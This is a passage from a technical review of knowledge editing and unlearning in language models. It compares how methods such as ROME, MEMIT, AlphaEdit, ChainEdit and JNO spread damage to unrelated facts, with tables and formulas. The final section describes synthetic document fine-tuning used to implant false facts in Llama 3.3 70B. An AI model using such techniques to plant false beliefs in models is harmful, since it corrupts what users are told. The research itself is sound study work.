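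They then edited single facts and varied the distance along the circle between the old and new answers. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, for a circle unrelated to the edit. It also includes edits that corrected a fact the model had wrong. PMET is a refinement of MEMIT.

| | Correcting an error | 1 place away | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
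| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

Nothing in this circle should have changed, so all of the loss is interference. Even a correct edit made the model worse overall, and ROME lost about 22 points of recall while fixing one mistake. False edits did little harm if the new answer was next to the old one, but moving it two places was enough to ruin the model. Distortion followed the same pattern. With ROME, R was about 12 times as high for a move of two places as for a move of one.

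Among the corrective edits, the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. This fits the idea that the broken rings cause the errors, and Nishi and colleagues regard the effect of distance as strong evidence for it, though not as proof. Alternatively, moving an entity further may require a larger change to the weights, which could damage both the rings and the recall without one causing the other.

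Damage is easier to identify in the toy model than in a real one, because a lost fact can't be mistaken for a change that the edit implied. Nishi and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't readily trust an editing method at scale if it fails on the toy model. But the toy model is also unusually fragile. It represents 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers, while real models use thousands, so its facts have to overlap far more. The table shows that one edit can wreck a model's unrelated knowledge, but its figures don't indicate how large the losses would be in a commercial system.

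Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3 8B, using the months of the year. They took prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of" and used MEMIT to replace September with August, July or June. They made 36 such edits in each test, in batches of four. The further the new answers were from the right ones, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The decline was gradual, so the model was getting worse at reasoning but hadn't collapsed. The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer. They couldn't give Mamba the exam because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

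Months are a special case because they form a neat circle and the edits repeatedly contradicted each other's surroundings. Most knowledge is less tidy. In a final test, Nishi and colleagues used ROME to reassign 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL, where the cities and countries form no clear shape. Reassigning a city to the country furthest away in the model's internal space caused about 15% more distortion than reassigning it to the closest one. The effect was in the same direction as in the toy model, but far weaker.

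## Predicting which facts an edit will affect

Someone about to edit a fact in a model doesn't know which other facts will change with it. They can't check every fact in the model, and if they check only facts about the same subject, they miss damage elsewhere. Researchers have looked for a measure of closeness between two facts that predicts whether editing one will alter the other. They have tried closeness in meaning, in gradients (how the facts depend on the weights) and in activations (the model's internal vectors). Closeness in gradients or activations measures entanglement, the overlap in how a particular model represents two facts.

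### Closeness in meaning

The simplest guess is that an edit harms knowledge about similar topics. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested this on unlearning, where a developer trains a model to lose a whole area of knowledge. A model that unlearns anthrax, for example, might also lose some of what it knew about flu or vaccines. They define the ripple effect as a curve:

R(x) = average of U(θ, c') − U(θ', c') over topics c' at distance x from the target

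U is the model's accuracy on questions about a topic, θ is its weights before unlearning, and θ' is its weights afterwards. If accuracy on topics at a given distance from the target falls from 80% to 65%, R is 15 points at that distance. Some of this loss is intended for topics close to the target.

To draw the curve, they needed questions at every distance. They began with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and proceeded in four steps:

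1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, named the main topic of each question, which produced 584 seed topics.
2. A search tool represented the meaning of each English Wikipedia article as a vector and found the 1,000 articles closest to each seed.
3. Claude extracted facts from these articles and wrote five multiple-choice questions about each topic, 352,961 in all.
4. The models answered the questions before and after unlearning.

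A comparison of eight unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B found that all eight did the most harm near the target. With nearly all of them, accuracy recovered as distance from the target increased. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains a model to respond as if it had never learned the topic. TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods used MMLU, a broad exam, and found little loss.

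Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the curve depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. The evidence is good for ELM, whose curve was nearly the same in four model families of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But they tested RMU on only two families, and the other six methods only on Llama-3.

Unlearning also lowered accuracy much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or closely related topics. A developer who checked only the WMDP score could believe that a model had lost its knowledge of a dangerous topic when it had mostly lost the answers to particular questions.

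The distances are approximate. Rinberg and colleagues asked paid workers which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the search tool 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other far away, but only about half the time when both were far away. The tool can also confuse things that share a name. It ranked an article about an album titled Agent Orange as the closest to the herbicide.

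The questions are also flawed, because the right answer is B or C in about 82% of them. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, since both models answer the same questions. But a badly damaged model that always chose C would score 44% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing, so the curve could understate the loss.

Even a perfect curve would only show that an edit tends to damage topics at some distance, not which of those topics it will damage. Distance in meaning is also the same for every model, so it can't capture effects that depend on how a particular model happens to store facts. For example, two unrelated subjects may share a key because their names end in the same token.

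### Closeness in gradients

A gradient lists, for every weight in a model, how much the probability of an answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare two facts by the cosine similarity of their gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

Here q is a question about a fact, a is its original answer, and ∇ is the gradient. The cosine is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

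This should work because a small change Δθ to the weights changes the probability of a_y by about ∇P(a_y | q_y) · Δθ. If the change follows the gradient of fact x, the effect on y is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradients are (2, 1, 0) for Ana's home city, (1, 2, 0) for her time zone and (0, 0, 3) for her allergy. The GradSim is 4/5 = 0.8 between the city and the time zone, and 0 between the city and the allergy. A small step along the city's gradient would therefore affect the time zone but not the allergy. Editors such as ROME make larger changes and calculate them differently, so the argument holds only roughly for them.

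Qin and colleagues tested GradSim with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, mainly using the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects. They measured how often the edited model gave the right new answer to a related question and how much more likely that answer had become. The correlation between GradSim and these measures reached 0.85.

This result is about facts that an edit should change, and a high GradSim was a good sign that they would. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the two RippleEdits criteria for facts that should stay the same. The results also fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

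They then looked at three failures, using an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** The models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" too. GradSim between a fact and its negation was very high.
- **Repeating the new answer.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model might say "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For such questions, GradSim was higher for the repeated answer than for the correct one.
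- **Another language.** They edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and questioned it in the other. It usually failed to give the new answer, and GradSim was close to zero, although the fact was the same.

The paper's abstract links all three failures to very low GradSim, but the paper's finding on negation contradicts this. High GradSim is better read as a sign that two answers will change together, whether or not they should. "Is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" share most of their words and apparently rely on many of the same weights, so an edit makes "Syria" a more likely answer to both.

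### Closeness in activations

A gradient has one number for each weight, so a single fact in an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 32 gigabytes. CLaRE, the method that Baser and colleagues developed, uses a single internal vector instead. It takes four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt for the first fact, such as "The capital of Denmark is".
2. Run the model only as far as the last critical layer, the deepest of the layers that causal tracing links to stored facts. This is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama-3 8B, and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.
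3. Save the vector at the subject's last token, here the end of "Denmark".
4. Do the same for the second fact and compute the cosine of the two vectors.

CLaRE depends very little on causal tracing, which is a poor guide to where to edit. CLaRE predicted the effects of edits almost as well with the layer chosen by tracing as with the best layer in each model. It did nearly as well with a layer a third of the way through the model, so a user can skip the tracing.

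To test CLaRE, Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from MQuAKE, RippleEdits and a third collection, Know-MRI. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs, each with a fact to edit and a control fact. They measured each edit's effect on the control fact in two ways. One was the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer. The other was the overall change in the model's output, calculated as the length of the vector of changes in its scores for all possible next tokens.

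They then computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the pairs with higher similarity always changed more. The table gives the range across five editing methods:

| | GradSim, original answer | CLaRE, original answer | GradSim, whole output | CLaRE, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
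| Llama-3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, but the correlations are probably higher than a user would see, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects in a trial edit with AlphaEdit. In a random sample, most pairs would probably change very little, and ranking many similar cases is harder than separating large effects from small ones.

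The paper's comparison of layers gives a second set of correlations that should match the last column but doesn't. For Llama-3 8B, they range from 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88, at the same layer and supposedly on the same pairs. The lower figures are still well above GradSim's, so the advantage probably holds, but its size for the newest model is uncertain.

CLaRE also needs less time, memory and storage than GradSim. On Llama-3 8B, comparing two facts took 0.3 seconds and 32 gigabytes of graphics memory with CLaRE, against 0.9 seconds and 92 gigabytes with GradSim. The difference is largest in storage. A CLaRE vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, so the whole collection fits into less than 200 megabytes, while the gradients would need about 370 terabytes. Without stored gradients, GradSim would take nearly two years on one machine to compare all 65 million pairs at 0.9 seconds each.

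### Graphs of entangled facts

The saved vectors can be used to map a whole collection before any edit. Baser and colleagues treated each fact as a point and linked two facts if their similarity was above 0.7. Edits to one fact had changed the other very little when their similarity was below that value, but the effects rose sharply above it. Most pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.6, so only a minority were linked.

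In GPT-J, the fact with the most links was Kate Winslet's British citizenship, with 1,257. Audrey Hepburn's places of burial, birth and death came next. The most connected fact in GPT-2 XL was the head of government of Spain, with 296 links, and in Llama-3 8B it was the head of government of Poland, with 89. The paper labels these numbers as facts that an edit "affects", but they are counts of similar vectors, not of answers observed to change after an edit. The counts also can't show that Llama-3 is safer to edit than GPT-J, because a model whose vectors are all more alike will have more links at any fixed threshold.

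Baser and colleagues suggest two uses for the graph. A tester with little time could edit the most connected facts first, because those edits are the most likely to cause widespread damage. A developer could also use the graph to choose a preservation set, which is a set of facts that an editing method must try to keep unchanged. To find such sets, they divided the graph into clusters with many internal links. One cluster in GPT-J held 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Protecting only other facts about the edited subject would miss most of the linked facts. They didn't test such a set with an editing method, so how much damage it would prevent is still unknown.

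### Whether entanglement causes the damage

GradSim and CLaRE both rely on correlations. An edit might damage entangled facts together for a reason other than their entanglement, such as the model having learned both poorly. Testing whether entanglement causes the damage would require changing the entanglement while keeping the data and the editing method fixed.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came close to this. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For a share of training that ranged from none to all across the models, they let biology articles update only a small group of weights reserved for biology. Models trained longer under this rule generally represented biology more separately from other subjects. They then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from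 each model and measured the harm to everything else.

For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models were damaged about a quarter as much as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, they were damaged about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. This is the best available evidence that entanglement is a cause of the damage. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training rule may have changed other things about the models besides entanglement. The models are also tiny, and removing all of biology is a much bigger change than recording Ana's move to San Francisco.

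Other work on unlearning has similar findings. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, in simple statistical models, unlearning one example does the most unnecessary harm to examples whose representations align with it. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern in language models, whose answers changed more on retained examples that were closer to the forgotten ones. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition for when an unlearning step can't reach the required level of forgetting without harming retained knowledge. Developers can check this condition before unlearning begins to see whether some harm is unavoidable at that step.

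### What similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that Ana's time zone depends on her home city and not the reverse. It also can't capture the asymmetry in the ROME example, where interference was stronger from Ben to Ana than from Ana to Ben.

CLaRE also can't distinguish between facts about one subject when the prompts begin with that subject, because it reads the vector at the subject's last token. "Ana lives in" therefore scores 1 with both "Ana is allergic to" and "Ana keeps the time zone of", just as these prompts share a key in ROME. A map based on these scores would link Ana's city as strongly to her allergy as to her time zone, although only the time zone should change with the city. Putting the relation first, as in "The time zone of Ana is", would change the score, so the result depends partly on the prompt's wording.

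The scores also predict only the size of a change, which doesn't show whether it is an error. The absolute change in log-probability is the same whether the right answer becomes twice as likely or half as likely. The measure of the whole output can also be misleading, because adding the same number to every token's score would count as a large change but leave every probability the same.

A high score does not guarantee a large change either. Baser and colleagues list six pairs with scores from 0.79 to 0.93 whose control facts changed little. In one, an edit to GPT-2 XL that made London the capital of Denmark hardly affected the fact about Sweden's capital, despite a score of 0.88. But they also count a change of 2.12 in log-probability as minimal. If the logarithms are natural, that change multiplies or divides an answer's probability by about eight, which could be enough to change the model's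 output.

The most serious gap concerns implied changes. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the facts around each RippleEdits edit into those that should change and those that shouldn't, and tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors made 62.5% of the implied changes and disrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

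Edits did more damage to facts that should have stayed the same when their keys were closer to the edited one, as CLaRE would predict. But among facts that should have changed, a moderate distance worked best. Very close keys could lower the success rate if the facts needed different new answers. The ROME formula offers a possible explanation. If the prompts for Ana's city and time zone produce nearly the same key, one matrix has to map two almost identical inputs to different answers, "San Francisco" and "Pacific Time".

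Huang and colleagues also measured how closely training had tied the two facts' parameters together. For most editors, this was more closely related to the implied changes than to the damage. That fits the results for GradSim, which predicted implied changes but not interference. CLaRE outperformed GradSim, but its test measured only how far a control fact moved, so the result doesn't show that CLaRE predicts better which facts will update correctly.

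A logical consequence of an edit can also be far from it by any of these measures. DiCaprio's citizenship is the same fact in Chinese as in English, yet GradSim between the two was close to zero. Ana's move affects whether she can take a call at nine, but a prompt about calls need not resemble one about cities. A low score therefore means that an edit will probably leave a fact unchanged, even if the fact should change.

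### Following chains of reasoning

Another approach is to ask the model how it gets from one fact to another. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), who later co-wrote CLaRE, do this in *ThinkEval*. *ThinkEval* addresses the problem that an edited model can give the new answer to a direct question while its other answers still imply the old one. For example, if an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, the model may still say that he is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, so anyone can recover the old answer with two questions.

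They build a graph for each model before editing it. They first check that the model correctly answers a question about the starting fact. They then ask the question again, prompting the model to reason step by step, and turn each statement in its reasoning into a triple. People remove false triples and add missing ones, and they extend the graph using the model's reasoning about the new triples. Every path of up to five steps from Harry Potter to Hogwarts becomes a chain of questions. The resulting benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains, 100 of them about Harry Potter.

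Their score, Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR), measures how much of each chain survives an edit:

IFR = Σ (R'_i / R_i)(1/√n_i) / Σ (1/√n_i)

R_i is the product of the probabilities of the original answers along chain i before the edit, R'_i is the same product after the edit, and n_i is the number of steps. Shorter chains get more weight. Suppose the edit reduces this product to 20% of its original value for a direct question and to 80% for a two-step chain. Their weights are 1 and 0.71, so the IFR is (0.20 + 0.57) / 1.71 = 0.45.

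AlphaEdit changed Harry Potter's school in Llama-3 8B with perfect efficacy, but 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. The direct question kept only 20% of its strength, while two-step chains kept 81% and five-step chains 40%. Baser and colleagues report an overall IFR of 0.78, but their figures for each chain length average to about 0.63 under the formula. Both values indicate that most of the old fact was still recoverable.

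The next table shows the results for Llama-3 8B on the whole benchmark. Preservation is the share of its original probability that an answer about another subject in the graph kept after the edit, averaged over all such answers.

| | Efficacy | IFR (lower is better) | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| RECT | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| PRUNE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
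| ROME | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

ROME and PRUNE seem to remove the old fact best, but they also did the most harm to other facts in the graph. A chain of facts breaks if any one of them is lost, so an editor can lower its IFR by making the model forget that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts. A good edit would change Harry's house but keep Gryffindor at Hogwarts, which would give a low IFR and high preservation. None of the five editors achieved both.

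Unlike similarity scores, these graphs have direction, and they identify particular links that a developer could change along with the edit. But a path between two facts doesn't always mean that one depends on the other. The model also links Harry to Transfiguration, a subject he studies under Minerva McGonagall, but he could presumably study it at another school with another teacher. People have to decide which links should break, as they do in belief revision.

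The method is also slow because someone has to reconstruct the links in weight memory by questioning the model and checking its answers by hand, whereas a memory store can save the link between two records when it writes them. KnowGIC covers a couple of dozen starting facts, while CLaRE can compare thousands automatically. For Ana's move, a developer could use a chain graph to list what should change, such as her time zone, and an entanglement graph to choose which unrelated facts to test for damage.

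## Methods that try to control how far an edit spreads

A developer who can predict which facts an edit will affect still needs a way to prevent interference and make the implied changes. Researchers have tried shielding other facts from the edit, making the implied changes along with the original edit, repairing damage afterwards, and teaching the model the new fact through ordinary training.

### Shielding other facts with AlphaEdit

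AlphaEdit starts from the same kind of calculation as MEMIT but removes the part of the update that would affect facts the model should keep. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of those facts as the columns of a matrix K₀, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They then look for directions at right angles to every one of these keys, which together form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in these directions and deletes the rest, so PK₀ = 0. If Δ is any update to the weights W, then:

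(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The layer therefore returns the same values for the protected keys as before, however large the update is. The method has three steps:

1. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and find its eigenvectors. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the protected keys use that direction.
2. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01. If the remaining ones form the columns of Û, then P = ÛÛᵀ. This matrix doesn't depend on the edit, so one calculation serves for all edits.
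3. Choose the Δ that minimizes ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term measures the error on the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third discourages changes to earlier edits.

For a first edit to a single fact, the solution changes the output for any key k' by:

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀPk') / (k*ᵀPk* + 1)

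This is almost the ROME formula, with P in place of C⁻¹. The fraction is zero for a protected key, because Pk' = 0. For the edited fact, it is s / (s + 1), where s is the squared length of the part of its key that lies outside the protected directions. The edit makes 90% of the requested change if s is 9, but only 20% if s is 0.25. If the key lies entirely within the protected directions, the edit has no effect. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also notes that the projection can weaken an edit whose key has a lot in common with the protected ones.

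Facts about one subject are the hardest case, because they can share a key. If K₀ includes Ana's allergy, the projection deletes her whole key and the model can't learn that she has moved. Leaving the allergy out of K₀ leaves it unprotected. AlphaEdit also doesn't make the other changes an edit implies, and if a developer protected Ana's old time zone by mistake, it would be harder to update.

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with other editors after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

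| | Edited fact | Rephrased | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama-3, and it kept that model's scores on six general tasks close to their original level for 3,000 edits. But the score on neighbouring facts fell by about 22 points on Llama-3 and 8 on GPT-J. One likely reason is that K₀ is only a sample, and the guarantee doesn't cover keys outside it.

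The null space is also only approximate. *BetaEdit* points out that real keys typically make some use of every direction, so no direction is at right angles to all of them. AlphaEdit treats little-used directions as unused, so PK₀ isn't quite zero and each edit slightly changes the protected outputs. *BetaEdit* measured this leakage on Llama-3 and found that it grew over 2,000 edits, often exceeding MEMIT's. But AlphaEdit kept more neighbouring facts than MEMIT in the table above, so the amount of leakage doesn't seem to determine how many answers change.

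*BetaEdit* restores the penalty for changing protected outputs, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also adds past edits to the facts that P protects and recomputes P periodically, for example every 1,000 edits. The paper reports that the method still works after 10,000 edits.

### AlphaEdit in other hands

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments with the published code and got nearly the same scores for the edited, rephrased and neighbouring facts. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the share of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer to the old one:

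| | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the protection stops working at around 5,000 edits, perhaps because the null space fills up. The GPT-J results make this doubtful. GPT-J's score at 10,000 edits covers all the edits, including the first 5,000, and it's hard to see how a model that had lost those facts could regain them by learning 5,000 others. Suresh and Hariharan accept that the score's recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation, and the earlier drop could be one too.

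The decline on Llama-3 is more convincing. The model's score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. It scored 69.4% on edited facts, close to the 72.7% that Gupta and colleagues found for AlphaEdit after the same number of edits.

AlphaEdit also failed on some models it wasn't designed for. After 2,000 edits, it scored 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45% on Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward module's output before adding it to the running vector, while AlphaEdit relies on changes to that output passing through unaltered. It scored 49% on Phi-3, but the unedited model already scored 46% on these false facts, so the test may not have worked for that model.

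The most worrying result is that edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their scores on the edited facts were nearly perfect. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable fault in the code that generates text, and replacing that code seemed to fix the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. They couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

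The usual two-answer scoring can't detect such a failure. *BetaEdit* uses a stricter rule, under which the new answer must be the model's top prediction. An unedited Qwen3 4B scored about 15% on neighbouring facts under this rule, while an unedited Qwen2.5 3B scored 84% in the reproduction study, which used two-answer scoring. The models are different but similar in size, so most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The high percentages in the tables above therefore show which of two answers a model prefers, though it might give neither in a conversation.

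### Editing the implied changes as well

Protection can at best leave other facts as they were. To update Ana's time zone, an editor needs to know that the time zone depends on her city. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, supply this knowledge as explicit rules and turn each implied change into an edit of its own:

1. For each relation they want to cover, they sample 10,000 pairs of subject and object from Wikidata. They look for other paths of up to three steps that often connect the same pairs, and for relations that often run in the opposite direction. A frequent path becomes a candidate rule. For example, people often have the nationality of the country where they were born.
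2. A language model judges whether each of the 3,120 candidates holds generally, and only those that do enter the rule set.
3. When an edit arrives, a program finds the rules that match its relation and fills in the names. If the edit gives Alice a new father, one rule makes her mother the new father's spouse.
4. The program asks the model who that spouse is and adds the answer to the list of edits.
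5. An ordinary editor then makes the original edit and the derived ones together.

A suitable rule for Ana would be that a person's time zone is that of their home city. The program would query the model for San Francisco's time zone and store Pacific Time as a second edit.

Dong and colleagues tested this on the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, undoing each edit before making the next. MEMIT-Merge is a version of MEMIT for several edits to one subject, and LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. The results for Llama-3 8B were:

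| | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 18.6% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0% | 58.7% | 41.9% | 37.0% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8% | 19.3% | 40.1% | 35.3% |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 98.2% | 61.5% | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| LoRA | 100.0% | 23.7% | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9% | 65.7% | 48.2% | 33.0% |

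Adding the derived edits roughly tripled logical generalization with every editor, so editors miss implied changes largely because those changes aren't included in the edit request. MEMIT lost ten points on the edited facts because the derived edits are often about the same subject, so they conflict with the original edits over the same key. MEMIT-Merge avoids most of this loss.

The method's main weakness is its rules. Dong and colleagues mined them for the relations in RippleEdits, so the results don't show how well the method would work on relations that nobody had prepared rules for. Two facts can also often occur together without one depending on the other. Many people's mothers are not married to their fathers, and taking a new nationality doesn't change a person's place of birth. If the model gives a wrong answer in step 4, the editor writes that mistake into the weights.

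Some rules also permit more than one change. Siblings usually have the same father, so if an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could change to match the other's. ChainEdit stores both possibilities and leaves the choice to the user or to another program. This is a sensible way to handle the underspecified edits that Hase and colleagues describe, but it means the process can't be fully automatic.

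The last two columns of the table show that ChainEdit does little to reduce interference. Even with ChainEdit, most of the facts that should have stayed the same were wrong after the edit.

### Planning the neighbourhood together

Adding more edits may not be enough when the facts have very similar keys, as the RippleEdits results of Huang and colleagues suggest. Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans all the changes around an edit before it touches the weights. It first uses rules to list the facts that should change and the facts that should stay the same. For each fact i that should change, it then chooses a new value v_i that minimizes the total of three costs:

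L = Σ −log P(o_i | v_i) + 1.2 Σ (1 + d_i) ‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + 0.9 Σ s_ij ‖v_i − v_j‖²

The first cost is high if a value doesn't lead the model to the right answer, o_i.

The second penalty discourages large changes. Here d_i is the highest absolute cosine similarity between the fact's key and the key of any fact to be preserved. The penalty for a change is up to twice as large if the key points in the same direction as a preserved one.

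The third penalty applies to pairs of facts that should both change. Its weight, s_ij, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared distance between their keys and a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is therefore large when two facts have similar keys but very different values. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 5 apart, the layer's matrix has to stretch the difference 50 times, which requires large weights in the matrix.

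Next, JNO checks whether the planned values would work. It rejects the whole plan if the first term averages more than 1.4 per token for the original edit or for more than one of the implied changes. That corresponds to an average probability of less than about 25% for each token of the answer. If the plan passes, JNO carries it out with AlphaEdit's projection.

Huang and colleagues made 839 RippleEdits edits in sequence, in batches of 10. These are the results for Llama-3 8B:

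| | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9% | 62.7% | 47.5% | 55.6% | 47.3% |
| JNO without the check | 98.9% | 66.4% | 52.5% | 66.5% | 57.2% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

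MEMIT's 58.3% for logical generalization is much higher than its 18.6% in the ChainEdit test because Huang and colleagues gave every editor the same list of surrounding facts to edit. Much of the improvement over plain MEMIT therefore comes from the list. Joint planning and the check add about ten more points for logical generalization, and a good deal more for facts that should stay the same.

Removing the second loss term lowered relation specificity by about 16 points and preservation by 19, while logical generalization hardly changed. Removing the third had its largest effect on the implied changes, which fell by about 11 points. So the two terms work roughly as designed.

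The check rejected 3.7% of the requests, which the table includes in the total. The check still raised logical generalization by 5.7 points. In a series of edits, a bad plan can damage facts from other edits, which would explain how refusing a few requests could help many others. If the system refuses a user's correction, the user needs another way to make it, such as putting the new fact in the prompt.

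The method also depends on having the right list. Huang and colleagues audited a sample of 200 requests from RippleEdits and judged 92.5% of the neighbourhoods to be valid, compared with 87% for another set of questions. These figures are for public facts with well-known relations, and the neighbourhood of a private fact, such as Ana's choice of pharmacy, would be harder to identify.

### Repairing the facts that moved

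Wang and colleagues, whose formula counts every ripple effect as damage, repair that damage after the edit with a method they call selective impact revision. It measures how well the model predicts each fact in a knowledge graph before and after the edit, picks the five or ten facts whose predictions worsened most, and trains the model on them again. Checking a whole graph would take too long, so they first check facts whose internal vectors are similar to those of the edited fact.

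They tested the method on a connected piece of a larger graph, with about 30,000 facts. The table shows the change in perplexity after 200 edits to randomly chosen facts, with higher numbers meaning more damage:

| | One step from the edit in the graph | Unconnected to the edit | Most similar to the edit inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 386.17 | 244.37 | 359.52 |
| MEMIT | 1.08 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
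| Revision of the top 5 facts | 0.32 | 1.24 | 1.42 |
| Revision of the top 10 facts | 0.23 | 1.53 | 1.42 |

Wang and colleagues report that revision reduces the ripple effect by 54.75% compared with the best existing editor. The absolute improvement was small because MEMIT had left little damage to repair, and choosing MEMIT over ROME made a far bigger difference. The benefit was also smallest for the facts most similar to the edit, even though the method treats these as the most vulnerable.

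A more basic problem is that the method can't distinguish harm from a correct implied change. If the graph still lists Ana's time zone as Sydney time after her move, retraining could restore that outdated fact. A developer would first have to remove or update every fact in the graph that the edit should change. ChainEdit's rules could identify some of these facts, but Wang and colleagues didn't combine the two methods.

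### Training the model on a new world

All the methods so far treat a fact as a short statement and calculate a change to the weights. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead uses a language model to write thousands of documents in which the new fact is true, then trains the model being edited on them, much as it was first trained on ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat facts learned this way like the rest of their knowledge.

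The method begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences. This removes much of the ambiguity of a bare edit. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might or might not change, and the description can specify which. A language model then generates a list of document types, such as news articles and textbooks, and drafts and revises documents of those types. The final training set has 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For most tests, Slocum and colleagues used the method to implant one false fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in most editing research.

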